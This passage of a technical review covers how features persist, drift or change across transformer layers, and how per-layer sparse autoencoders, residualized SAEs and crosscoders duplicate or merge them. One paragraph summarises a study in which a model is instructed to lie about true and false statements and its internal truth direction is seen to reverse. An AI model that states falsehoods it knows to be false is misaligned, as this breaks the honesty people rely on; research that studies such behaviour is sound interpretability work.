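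This result counts against the simplest form of drift, in which the whole stream changes coordinates from layer to layer and the tuned lens changes them back. It doesn't rule out other forms. The lens was trained only to predict the next token, so its maps need not align features that matter for something else. Each map is also a single matrix, which is fully determined by its effect on as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions. If there are more features than dimensions and each feature has rotated independently, no single matrix can undo the drift. If the content itself changes between layers, no alignment would make the latents last.

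### Following one concept through the layers

A more direct way to look for drift is to estimate a concept's direction separately at each layer. Henry (2026) did this in *Geometric Evolution Maps* for 17 concepts, such as credibility and formality, in 29 models. The direction at a layer was the difference between the average activation on sentences that express the concept and on matched sentences that do not. Henry divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where the two sets of sentences were furthest apart, then compared the directions at the start and end of a region. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine (ignoring its sign) was 0.285. Estimation noise alone would have given about 0.970, so the directions do change within regions.

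Directions used to steer models turn in a similar way. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a steering direction had a cosine of about 0.5 with its own version two layers away, and eight layers away the cosine was close to that of random vectors. This held in all four models, which have 28 to 34 layers. One exception was a direction for a persona with a given attitude to risk, which kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. The relations between different directions at the same layer were much more stable than the directions themselves, which suggests that many directions turn together. If so, a single map per layer could undo much of the turning, though perhaps not the map that the tuned lens learned.

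But a direction can turn even when the original feature does not drift, because the difference between two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of sentences. Suppose this difference starts as a vector of length 1, and later layers add perpendicular features that also distinguish the sets, with a combined length of 3.4. The cosine between the old and new differences is then about 0.28, close to Henry's average, although the original feature is still there at full strength. The same can happen when the intermediate feature of a multi-step circuit stays in the stream.

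One can test whether the original feature is still readable by applying a readout trained at one layer to another. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for a direction that predicts a model's preferences. From layer 26 on, a readout trained at any layer predicted well at any other, and the directions had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another. This feature therefore lasts, along a similar direction, through the later half of a deep model. Readouts from early layers worked poorly on late activations, and their directions were nearly perpendicular to the late ones. The early features may have drifted or ended, or other features may have masked them.

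Results from SAEs trained separately at each layer differ on how long features last. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies transformers trained on gene activity in single cells and reports that 98.2% of the latents at the first layer had a similar decoder vector in three layers or fewer. By contrast, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites work in which most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers.

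How long a feature lasts seems to depend on what it represents. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared latents that respond to one particular token with latents that respond to several unrelated things. Between the first two layers, the directions of single-token latents matched 10.7 standard deviations better than random pairs, compared with 4.0 for the other latents. A token's identity doesn't change with context, so it needs less rewriting from layer to layer.

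Training may also make features last across more layers. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), the average number of layers over which a feature was active grew as the image models trained.

### Content that changes with depth

In some cases we can see the content change. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave a model true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. Under each instruction they computed the direction that separates true statements from false ones, then compared the two directions at the same layer. A change of coordinates that affects both conditions alike cancels out in this comparison, so ordinary drift can't explain a difference between the two directions.

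The directions for lying and honesty began roughly parallel. In the middle layers the lying direction rotated until it was perpendicular to the honest one, and by the later layers it pointed almost the opposite way. A natural explanation is that the model first represents whether the statement is true and then whether it will call the statement true, and lying reverses the second. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when a model had to swap left and right to take another person's point of view.

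Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of attention heads from the lying runs into the honest runs. Copying a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the effect on the answer, and the direction turned further as they copied more heads. They conclude only that the turning and the behaviour have a common cause. Still, this looks much more like a multi-step circuit than a single feature that lasts, since later layers transform an earlier judgment into a different one. A label like "truth" can hide the change, because a researcher can sort the same statements into true and false at every layer.

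*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) offers broader evidence that content changes across layers. It proposes that models work in four overlapping stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features that depend on context. From about the middle, layers turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the last few layers suppress whatever is no longer useful.

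Some of their evidence comes from linear probes that test whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. A probe trained separately at each layer can adapt to a drifting direction, so drift alone should not reduce its accuracy. The fall therefore suggests that word meaning becomes harder to read out in later layers, through erasure or interference. The results also support the first premise in a weak sense, since the information is available at many layers, even if no single direction carries it through all of them.

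Predictions of the next token also change gradually. They are usually measured with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the stream at an earlier layer. The tuned lens corrects the logit lens's bias, which is about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report that the top guesses in early layers are mostly common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the intermediate prediction began to approach the final one near the middle of the network, where layers switch from erasing to strengthening. Steady progress towards an answer fits amplification and joint computation equally well, while replacing a guess means that the content has changed. The lenses track only the prediction, so they can miss features that do not yet affect it.

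### Whether layers build on one another

Researchers need to intervene on a model to distinguish joint computation from amplification and multi-step circuits. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the top token. The exception was the first layer, where interference was catastrophic in every model. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting. After a swap, the originally later layer no longer receives the earlier layer's output, so a swap should break a multi-step circuit but leave joint computation intact. The result suggests that much of what middle layers do doesn't depend on their order.

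Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed them little, even though layers in that half mattered as much for the final prediction as earlier ones. One would expect this if late layers contributed separate shares to the same prediction. Kim and Lim, by contrast, measured strong dependence between neighbouring layers, but they averaged over depth and used smaller models. Such an average could hide a shift from step-by-step processing in the first half to mostly parallel processing in the second.

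Deeper models also seem to stretch the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the larger model used its extra layers for wholly new computations, some of those layers should have had no good match in the smaller model. The result supports the argument that a model with more layers than computational steps will spread a step over several layers. But the maps compare whole activation vectors, so they can't show which features are spread out, or whether the layers that share a step compute it jointly or amplify one another's results.

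## How single-layer dictionaries split and duplicate features

The second premise is that a dictionary trained on a single layer splits or misses a feature that spans several layers. Splitting can produce at most one copy of the feature for each layer it stays in the residual stream, which means up to three copies for a feature that lasts three layers and up to 26 for one that lasts through a 26-layer model.

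### Thirteen latents for three features

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model in which three features become 13 latents because each of five layers has its own SAE. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream from layer $L$ to layer $L+4$, and the MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, for example with an AND, into feature 3.

The causal graph has 14 arrows. Ten run from a latent to its copy at the next layer (four for feature 1, four for feature 2 and two for feature 3). The other four show how feature 3 is computed, with one arrow from each input at each of the two MLPs. With an ideal joint dictionary, two arrows would be enough.

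Ten of the 12 arrows that the simpler graph omits show only that a feature is still present. The other two show that a second MLP also helped to compute feature 3, and the simpler graph loses this information.

The example assumes that every SAE finds every feature cleanly, so it illustrates duplication but not joint computation.

### Duplicates in trained dictionaries

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for duplicates in GPT-2 small, using public SAEs with 24,576 latents at each of its 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated the activations of latents at neighbouring layers. They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95.

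One chain of latents responds to the word "panic". It has one latent at each of layers 0 to 5, and each correlates with the next at 0.96 to 0.99. But the automatic labels for these six latents range from the word "panic" to a general sense of urgency or crisis, so someone reading only the labels could easily mistake one feature for several.

Most latents were not part of such chains. At each layer, more than half had no counterpart in a neighboring layer, and in the later layers the share rose to 80%. These figures depend heavily on the similarity threshold, which Balcells and colleagues set by having a person judge whether pairs of labels meant the same thing. A feature that becomes more selective across layers can fall below that threshold. For example, a latent at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific texts, while a related one at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence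 in court.

A latent might also seem to disappear because the next SAE did not learn it. To check for this, Balcells and colleagues took the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE could not reconstruct, and measured how much of it lay along the vanished latent's direction. They found no sign of the missing features there, which suggests that they had ended, split or merged. The check would miss a feature that had drifted to a new direction.

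Comparing decoder vectors instead of activations gives different numbers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* uses a much looser criterion, a cosine of 0.3, about three times the average for random pairs.

| Model | Criterion for a match | Latents with a match at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Balcells and colleagues) | Correlation of at least 0.95 | Under half, falling to about 20% in later layers |
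| GPT-2 small (*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*) | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 13% from layer 0 to 1, 84% from 1 to 2, then 60–70% |
| Gemma 2 2B (same source) | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 17% from layer 0 to 1, 48% from 1 to 2, then over 95% |

In both models, the latents change sharply after layer 0, probably because that layer mostly encodes which token is present, before attention has moved much information between positions. In later layers, many latents have related latents at neighbouring layers, but only a minority have near-exact copies. Overlap is lower in the single-cell models of *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, where only 2–3% of latents match one at the adjacent layer.

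*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduces SAE Match, a method for matching whole dictionaries without running any text through the model. It pairs each latent at one layer with exactly one at another, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between the paired weights.

Differences in scale get in the way. The SAEs they used switch a latent on only if its value exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and these thresholds rise with depth as the stream's vectors grow longer. The decoder vectors keep similar lengths, so they don't reflect this growth. SAE Match therefore moves the threshold into the weights before comparing them. With $e_i$ for a latent's encoder vector and $d_i$ for its decoder vector, it sets

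$$e_i' = e_i / \theta_i, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i d_i$$

and divides the encoder bias by $\theta_i$ as well. The new threshold is 1 and the SAE's output is unchanged, but the decoder vectors now have lengths that reflect the scale of their layer.

Balagansky and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B and had another language model compare the descriptions of matched latents. Almost no pairs had the same meaning before layer 10, but the share rose from layer 10 on. The similarity between a latent and its matches at later layers declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

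Differences between the dictionaries may explain much of the failure to match features in early layers. Their L0, the average number of latents active per token, was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and dictionaries with such different L0 will divide similar activations differently. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even L0, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better.

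They also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, replaced each latent with its match, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. After layer 10, this did little damage to the model's predictions. However, decoding with the original layer's dictionary worked at least as well, so the test shows mainly that activations in neighbouring layers are similar.

### Faults inside a single layer

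Duplication across layers is easy to confuse with faults that a dictionary has at one layer, such as feature splitting, and a joint dictionary may well share those faults. In feature splitting, one latent can give way to several narrower ones as a dictionary grows, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "math". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". These two latents divide the tokens between them at one site, whereas duplicates across layers are active on the same tokens at different sites.

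The share of a dictionary's latents that reappear in a dictionary of another size varies. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that between 48% and 73% of the latents in dictionaries of three sizes had close matches in larger ones. Joint dictionaries also vary in size, and features still split in cross-layer transcoders.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to track a general property but stays off in some cases because a more specific latent represents the property there instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to most words starting with "S" but not to "short". A latent for "short" is active on that word instead, and it also carries the first-letter information. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had little effect once they had taken out the latent's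 component along the "starts with S" direction.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so that the word "short" produces $p + c$. Two separate latents reconstruct this with an activation of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent along $p + c$, scaled to unit length, reconstructs it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower as long as the general "starts with S" latent stays off. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The penalty favors absorption in a joint dictionary too, because "short" starts with "S" at every layer.

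Absorption can also make a persistent feature seem to change. If the SAE at layer 3 absorbs "starts with S" into its latent for "short" and the SAE at layer 4 does not, the two "starts with S" latents will be active on different tokens even though the model's feature is the same.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random starting point of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs, with 16,384 latents each, on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a latent from one run had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in about 75% of the other runs.

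Most latents in the GPT-2 experiment appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often, and removing them changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace in each run. The SAEs seem to have learned different axes within the same region of activation space.

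If two SAEs on the same layer share only three quarters of their latents, SAEs on neighbouring layers would probably share no more than that, even if nothing changed between the layers. Some of the latents that Balcells and colleagues counted as appearing or disappearing may therefore be due to chance in training. The experiments used different criteria, so one can't simply subtract one figure from the other.

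Near-copies can also occur within one dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that in standard SAEs, about 26% of the ten most dominant latents had a near-copy at the same layer. Merging latents across layers would not necessarily merge these near-copies.

### Grouping duplicates after training

Someone who prefers per-layer dictionaries can reply that duplicates aren't errors. If "panic" is in the residual stream at six layers, each of the six latents correctly describes the stream at one layer. An analyst who wants to know what layer 4's attention can read needs a description of the stream at that layer, including everything earlier layers put there. On this view, researchers can simply group the duplicate latents after training.

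The reply works well for features that persist with little change, because their latents are active on the same tokens. It does not help with features that several layers compute jointly when the dictionaries are trained on MLP outputs. If no layer's dictionary has a clean latent for such a feature, there is nothing to group. The match rates above measure only duplication, so they don't show how often dictionaries miss a feature because layers compute it jointly.

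In the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the effect on predictions. The randomness in training that made Lindsey and colleagues doubt that grouping would work is therefore less of a concern for the most important latents.

Distance between layers is a bigger problem. When Balagansky and colleagues chained matches between neighbouring layers to reach a distant one, the matches stayed good across nearby layers but got worse farther away. One-to-one matching also has to give every latent a partner, even one that has just appeared or is about to split.

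*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* describes a more flexible approach. For each latent in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the method finds the most similar decoder vector in each of the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A latent with a close match only in the earlier stream was probably carried over, and one with a match only in the attention or MLP output is probably new. If a latent has matches in both the earlier stream and either output, the layer has probably processed an existing feature. Linking these matches from layer to layer produces a flow graph, in which several latents can share a predecessor.

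The links have some causal support. Removing a latent's closest predecessor from the model's activations turned the latent off more often than removing one chosen at random from its five closest. When a latent had several active predecessors, removing one weakened it less, so a single link can fail to fully explain a latent. Using flow graphs to change related latents at several layers also suppressed a topic in generated text better than changing the starting set alone. Someone who finds only one copy of a feature may therefore fail to remove it.

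Decoder vectors remain unreliable for matching latents across many layers, because feature directions change from layer to layer. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, instead compare latents by the contexts in which they are most active. They represent each context by the model's activations in a shared reference space, then compute how far one latent's contexts would have to move to coincide with another's. This method matched latents more accurately than decoder vectors did, both between neighbouring layers and across many layers. A method based on contexts could still group two different features that usually occur together.

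To explain one prompt, researchers need to group only the latents active on it. They often do this by hand, and the seven-step Copenhagen chain would be an easy case. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping by comparing latents by what influences them and what they influence. It separates latents with opposite effects on the output, even when their inputs are similar. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automatic procedure grouped about 27 of the 45 transcoder latents in an average graph, across 100 prompts about capitals. The rest stayed separate, though not every latent should belong to a group.

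### Training each layer on what is new

Another fix prevents duplicate features instead of grouping them. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) introduced the residualized SAE, which learns only the part of a layer's activation that an earlier layer does not predict.

1. Choose a few layers and collect their activations. For Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18.
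2. For each consecutive pair, fit an affine map (a matrix $A$ plus a constant vector $c$) that predicts the later activation $h'$ from the earlier one $h$.
3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual, $r = h' - (Ah + c)$.
4. Train an SAE on $r$ after rescaling it. The first chosen layer has no predecessor, so its SAE learns the ordinary activation minus its mean.
5. To reconstruct the later activation, pass the earlier layer's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ through the map and add the SAE's reconstruction of the residual, which gives $\hat{h}' = A\hat{h} + c + \hat{r}$.

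A feature that persists unchanged is easy to predict, so it should mostly drop out of the residual. So should a feature that a layer always amplifies by the same factor or rotates in the same way. But a single matrix can't undo every kind of drift, which is also a limitation of the tuned lens.

A newly computed feature mostly stays in the residual, because an affine map can't reproduce a nonlinear step. Suppose a later layer computes the AND of two independent features, each present on 10% of tokens. The best affine prediction of the AND is 0.19 when both features are present and 0.09 when only one is, which leaves residuals of 0.81 and −0.09. Most of the new feature survives the subtraction, but the residual also responds weakly when only one input is present.

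In Pythia, the residualized SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents per layer. Their decoder vectors also overlapped less. With 80 latents active, a latent's highest cosine similarity with any other averaged 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. Both averages are low, so most latents in either type had no near-identical counterpart.

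Even so, the residualized SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs when each SAE received activations from an unmodified run. With 320 active latents per layer and all four layers replaced, the cross-entropy (the model's average prediction error) was 2.398, close to the original model's 2.260. The comparison somewhat favours the residualized SAEs, because their reconstruction at layer 18 combines active latents from all four dictionaries, while an ordinary SAE at that layer uses only its own.

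A harder test replaces the layers one after another in a single run, so later dictionaries receive the errors of earlier ones. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. Even with residualized SAEs, perplexity was two to three times that of the original model. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when few latents were active, but residualized ones overtook them at 160.

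Poduval and colleagues also measured whether the effects of replacing several layers add up. They call the difference overinteraction:

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_\ell$$

Here $\Delta_S$ is the rise in cross-entropy from replacing all the layers in the set $S$ together, and $\Delta_\ell$ is the rise from replacing layer $\ell$ alone. If replacing layer 6 raises cross-entropy by 0.3, replacing layer 12 raises it by 0.4, and replacing both raises it by 0.5, then overinteraction is 0.5 − (0.3 + 0.4) = −0.2. A negative value could arise if both dictionaries lose the same information, because that loss is counted twice when the separate rises are added. A positive value would mean that the errors make each other worse.

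Ordinary SAEs had large negative overinteraction in Pythia, especially with few active latents. With 80 or more active latents, the residualized SAEs had overinteraction much closer to zero, so single-layer tests predicted the joint result better. This fits the claim that ordinary dictionaries duplicate information, but does not prove it. The measure also does not show which method does less damage overall, because overinteraction is zero whenever two errors simply add, however large they are.

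The residualized latents helped on some tasks but not others. In Pythia, with 40 active latents, classifiers that used only the five best residualized latents reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ordinary SAEs. Ordinary SAEs scored higher at all four sparsity levels on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting latents removes an unwanted cue without harming the main task. This was true whether the deletions were spread over the layers or made at each one.

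### Training neighbouring dictionaries to correspond

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) keep a dictionary at every layer but train each one to predict the next layer's latents. They first train each dictionary to predict the next layer's activations with 64 active latents, and the last one to predict the model's output. They then continue training with 32 active latents, from the last layer backwards. At this stage, they pass each dictionary's prediction through the next layer's encoder and train the dictionary to make the resulting latents match those that the real activation produces.

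To measure correspondence, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder vector by every encoder vector at the next layer, then computed what share of the total connection strength came from the five strongest connections. In GPT-2 small, the share was 49.5% for their dictionaries, 20.6% for ordinary SAEs, 34.5% for crosscoders and 31.5% for cross-layer transcoders. The order was similar in the other seven models. As they acknowledge, this measure overlaps with what they trained the dictionaries to do, so a high score mainly confirms that the training worked.

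Their other tests are more informative. They used latents to steer a model's sentiment and truthfulness, adjusting each method so that it changed the output distribution by the same amount. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in 12. Deleting its most active latents also changed the output more, on average, than deleting those of the strongest competitor, an SAE trained to preserve the model's output. The smallest Pythia model was an exception in both tests.

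In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues followed a latent for positive evaluations from layer 14 to layer 17, while other latents split, merged or gradually stopped having a clear match in later layers. The method links such copies without merging them, so the imaginary model would still need 13 latents. When Kaneko and colleagues made all the layers share one encoder, latents corresponded less well between layers than with separately trained SAEs, and the dictionaries preserved the model's output worst of all the methods compared.

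## Crosscoders: one dictionary for all layers

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several layers at once, so one latent can represent a feature that is present at six layers. Matching or linking latents after training still leaves a separate copy for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of crosscoders that read from one site and write to one site.

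### From many layers to one set of activations

Let $a^\ell$ be the model's activation vector at layer $\ell$ on some token. This vector usually comes from the residual stream, but it can also be an MLP's output.

1. Each latent $i$ has a separate encoder vector $e_i^\ell$ for every layer. The crosscoder takes the dot product of each one with that layer's activation, sums the results over all layers, adds a bias $b_i$, and sets a negative total to zero:

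$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell e_i^\ell \cdot a^\ell + b_i\Big)$$

2. The result, $f_i$, is the latent's only activation on that token. All the layers share it.

3. Each latent also has a separate decoder vector $d_i^\ell$ for every layer. To rebuild layer $\ell$, the crosscoder multiplies these by the shared activations and adds a constant vector for that layer:

$$\hat a^\ell = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^\ell + c^\ell$$

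Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert a^\ell - \hat a^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert$$

Here $\lVert d_i^\ell \rVert$ is the latent's decoder norm at layer $\ell$, the length of the vector it writes there. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training, because otherwise the layers with the longest activation vectors would dominate the error.

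The sum in step 1 lets a crosscoder handle joint computation. In the earlier example with look-alikes, the MLPs of layers 3, 4 and 5 each write 1 along a direction $u$ when the feature is present, but 1, 0 and −1 on look-alike A. A crosscoder latent with encoder vector $u$ at all three MLPs gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 on the right token and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 on look-alike A. With a decoder vector of $u/3$ at each layer, it then reconstructs the correct value of 1 at each layer. This works because the crosscoder adds the contributions before it applies the ReLU. If it set negative values to zero at each layer first, the latent would get 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 on look-alike A.

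### What counts as the same feature

The dictionaries of Yun and colleagues and of Lawson and colleagues also covered every layer, but they gave each latent one direction, so activity at two layers belonged to the same feature if it pointed the same way. A crosscoder instead groups activity that occurs on the same inputs, whatever its direction at each layer.

A crosscoder needs only one latent for a feature whose direction changes across layers, because the latent has a different decoder vector at each layer. A fixed-direction dictionary needs a second latent once the direction has changed far enough.

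The criteria also give different results when a direction stays the same but the inputs that activate it change. The "left" latent that Yun and colleagues found responded to every sense of the word at layer 0 and almost only to the verb by layer 4. It counted as one latent because it kept the same direction. A crosscoder latent has the same activation at layer 0 as at layer 4, so a crosscoder would need at least two latents, one for the word and one for the verb.

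The crosscoder's criterion can mistake different features for one when they occur on the same inputs. In the three-way AND, layer 3 computes whether $a$ and $b$ are both present, and layer 4 combines the result with $c$. If $c$ is almost always present in the training text whenever $a$ and $b$ are, the intermediate and final features have nearly identical activations. One latent can then reconstruct both, with a different decoder vector at each layer, and the multi-step circuit will look like a single feature whose direction changes between layers. The merged latent would be wrong on the rare tokens where $a$ and $b$ are present without $c$, but those errors add little to the training loss.

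### What it costs to write to many layers

The penalty in the loss adds up a latent's decoder norms. One could also join its decoder vectors end to end into one long vector and take the norm of that:

$$\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert^2}$$

The two penalties treat shared latents very differently, though Lindsey and colleagues note that this joint norm might seem the natural choice. If a latent has an activation of 1 and writes a unit vector to each of $N$ layers, the summed norms are $1 + 1 + \dots + 1 = N$, while the joint norm is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$.

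We can see which solution each penalty favors by comparing this latent with $N$ separate latents that together produce the same output, each writing a unit vector to one layer. The table also includes a rule that counts active latents.

| Measure of sparsity | One shared latent | $N$ separate latents | With 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed norms | $N$ | $N$ | 18 against 18 |
| Joint norm | $\sqrt{N}$ | $N$ | 4.2 against 18 |
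| Number of active latents | 1 | $N$ | 1 against 18 |

So merging latents lowers a crosscoder's penalty only under the joint norm or a count of latents. With summed norms, which Lindsey and colleagues used in all their reported experiments, merging doesn't change the penalty. It does free space in the dictionary, because one shared latent replaces 18 and leaves 17 for other features.

The penalties also treat weak contributions differently. If a latent writes a unit vector to one layer and a vector of length 0.1 to another, the summed norms are 1.1 and the joint norm is about 1.005. Writing a little to every layer barely increases the joint norm, so latents tend to spread across layers under that penalty. Summed norms penalize each layer's contribution separately, which favours latents specific to a few layers.

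Summed norms also allow a fair comparison with SAEs. A set of separate SAEs is equivalent to a crosscoder in which each latent reads from and writes to only one layer, and with summed norms that crosscoder's loss is the total of the SAEs' losses. With the joint norm, a crosscoder could get a lower loss merely by spreading its latents over more layers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest the joint norm when neither layer-specific latents nor this comparison matters, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model.

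Some evidence about these incentives comes from crosscoders trained on two models instead of several layers, usually a model before and after fine-tuning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that summed norms produce latents exclusive to one model and that a joint norm does not. It also describes a bias towards shared latents, which arises because a latent that writes equally to both models incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both, doubling its net benefit. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, shared features take up most of it. The remaining exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. A toy model with known features reproduced this when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 features, but not when 4,096 latents had to represent 450.

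The same arithmetic applies to layers. A feature that is equally strong at 18 layers offers up to 18 times the net benefit of one confined to a single layer. A crosscoder of limited size should therefore favour features that span many layers, and it may leave out local ones or combine several of them in one latent.

Summed norms can also hide a feature at layers where it is weak. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and its feature has strength $w$ at some layer. If the latent writes a vector of length $d$ in the right direction, that layer's share of the loss is $(w - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is smallest when $d = w - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, any feature with a strength of 0.1 or less gets a decoder norm of zero at that layer, even though the model represents it there. With the joint norm, a latent that also writes a unit vector at another layer would have a decoder norm of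 about 0.09 for a feature of strength 0.1.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports this effect in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model also corresponded to something in the base model. In some cases the penalty had shrunk the base decoder vector to zero. In others the crosscoder represented the same concept with different latents in the two models, which a penalty on summed norms does not discourage.

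Both problems mostly disappeared when they switched to BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalize decoder norms. Later crosscoders for layers, such as those in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), often use this rule. BatchTopK favors merging much more than summed norms do, because a shared latent counts only once toward the fixed number, however many separate copies it replaces.

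### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a language model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. Both methods used the same sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. For each compute budget, they tried different numbers of latents and training steps and kept the best combination. They described the work as preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting.

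With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss on held-out data than the single-layer dictionaries. It could represent similar activity at several layers with one latent and use the rest for other features. This is good evidence that many latents in single-layer dictionaries are duplicates, because the crosscoder's sparsity penalty sums norms across layers, so merging duplicates does not in itself lower the penalty.

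The advantage reversed when the methods were compared by training compute. Each crosscoder latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for all 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. If both methods trained for the same number of steps, this would mean that one crosscoder latent replaced about nine SAE latents. This estimate is rough because the best number of steps could differ between the methods. It suggests that layers share a great deal, but it doesn't imply that most features last through the whole model.

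The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that it needed far fewer active latents, counted across all layers, for the same reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues counted every latent active on a token, adding up the counts of the 18 SAEs. If each SAE has 50 active latents, for example, the total is 900. A crosscoder with 200 active latents that each write to 4.5 layers on average also has an average of 50 per layer, but its total is only 200.

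Part of that gain comes from counting each crosscoder latent once, however many layers it writes to. The crosscoder still had to fit all the layers with one set of activations, which would be impossible if the layers had little in common. But the SAEs' total included every duplicate, so the experiment does not show how a crosscoder compares with SAEs whose duplicates are grouped after training.

To reduce compute, Lindsey and colleagues also tried restricting each latent to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. A window of one layer gives ordinary SAEs, and a window of 18 gives the full crosscoder. The loss improved at a fairly steady rate as the window grew. If most features lasted about five layers, the improvement should have slowed sharply beyond a window of five. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute, so there was no ideal width.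 This suggests that features vary widely in how many layers they cover.

A loss summed over layers can also hide a poor fit at some of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a crosscoder trained at 17 sites in a small model that writes children's stories. When reconstructed activations replaced the real ones in the first layer, the model kept over 90% of the performance it would lose if that layer's MLP output were set to zero. In the last layer, it kept only 13%. The crosscoder had just 1,536 latents, twice the dimension of the residual stream, so a larger one might do better.

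### Strength and direction across layers

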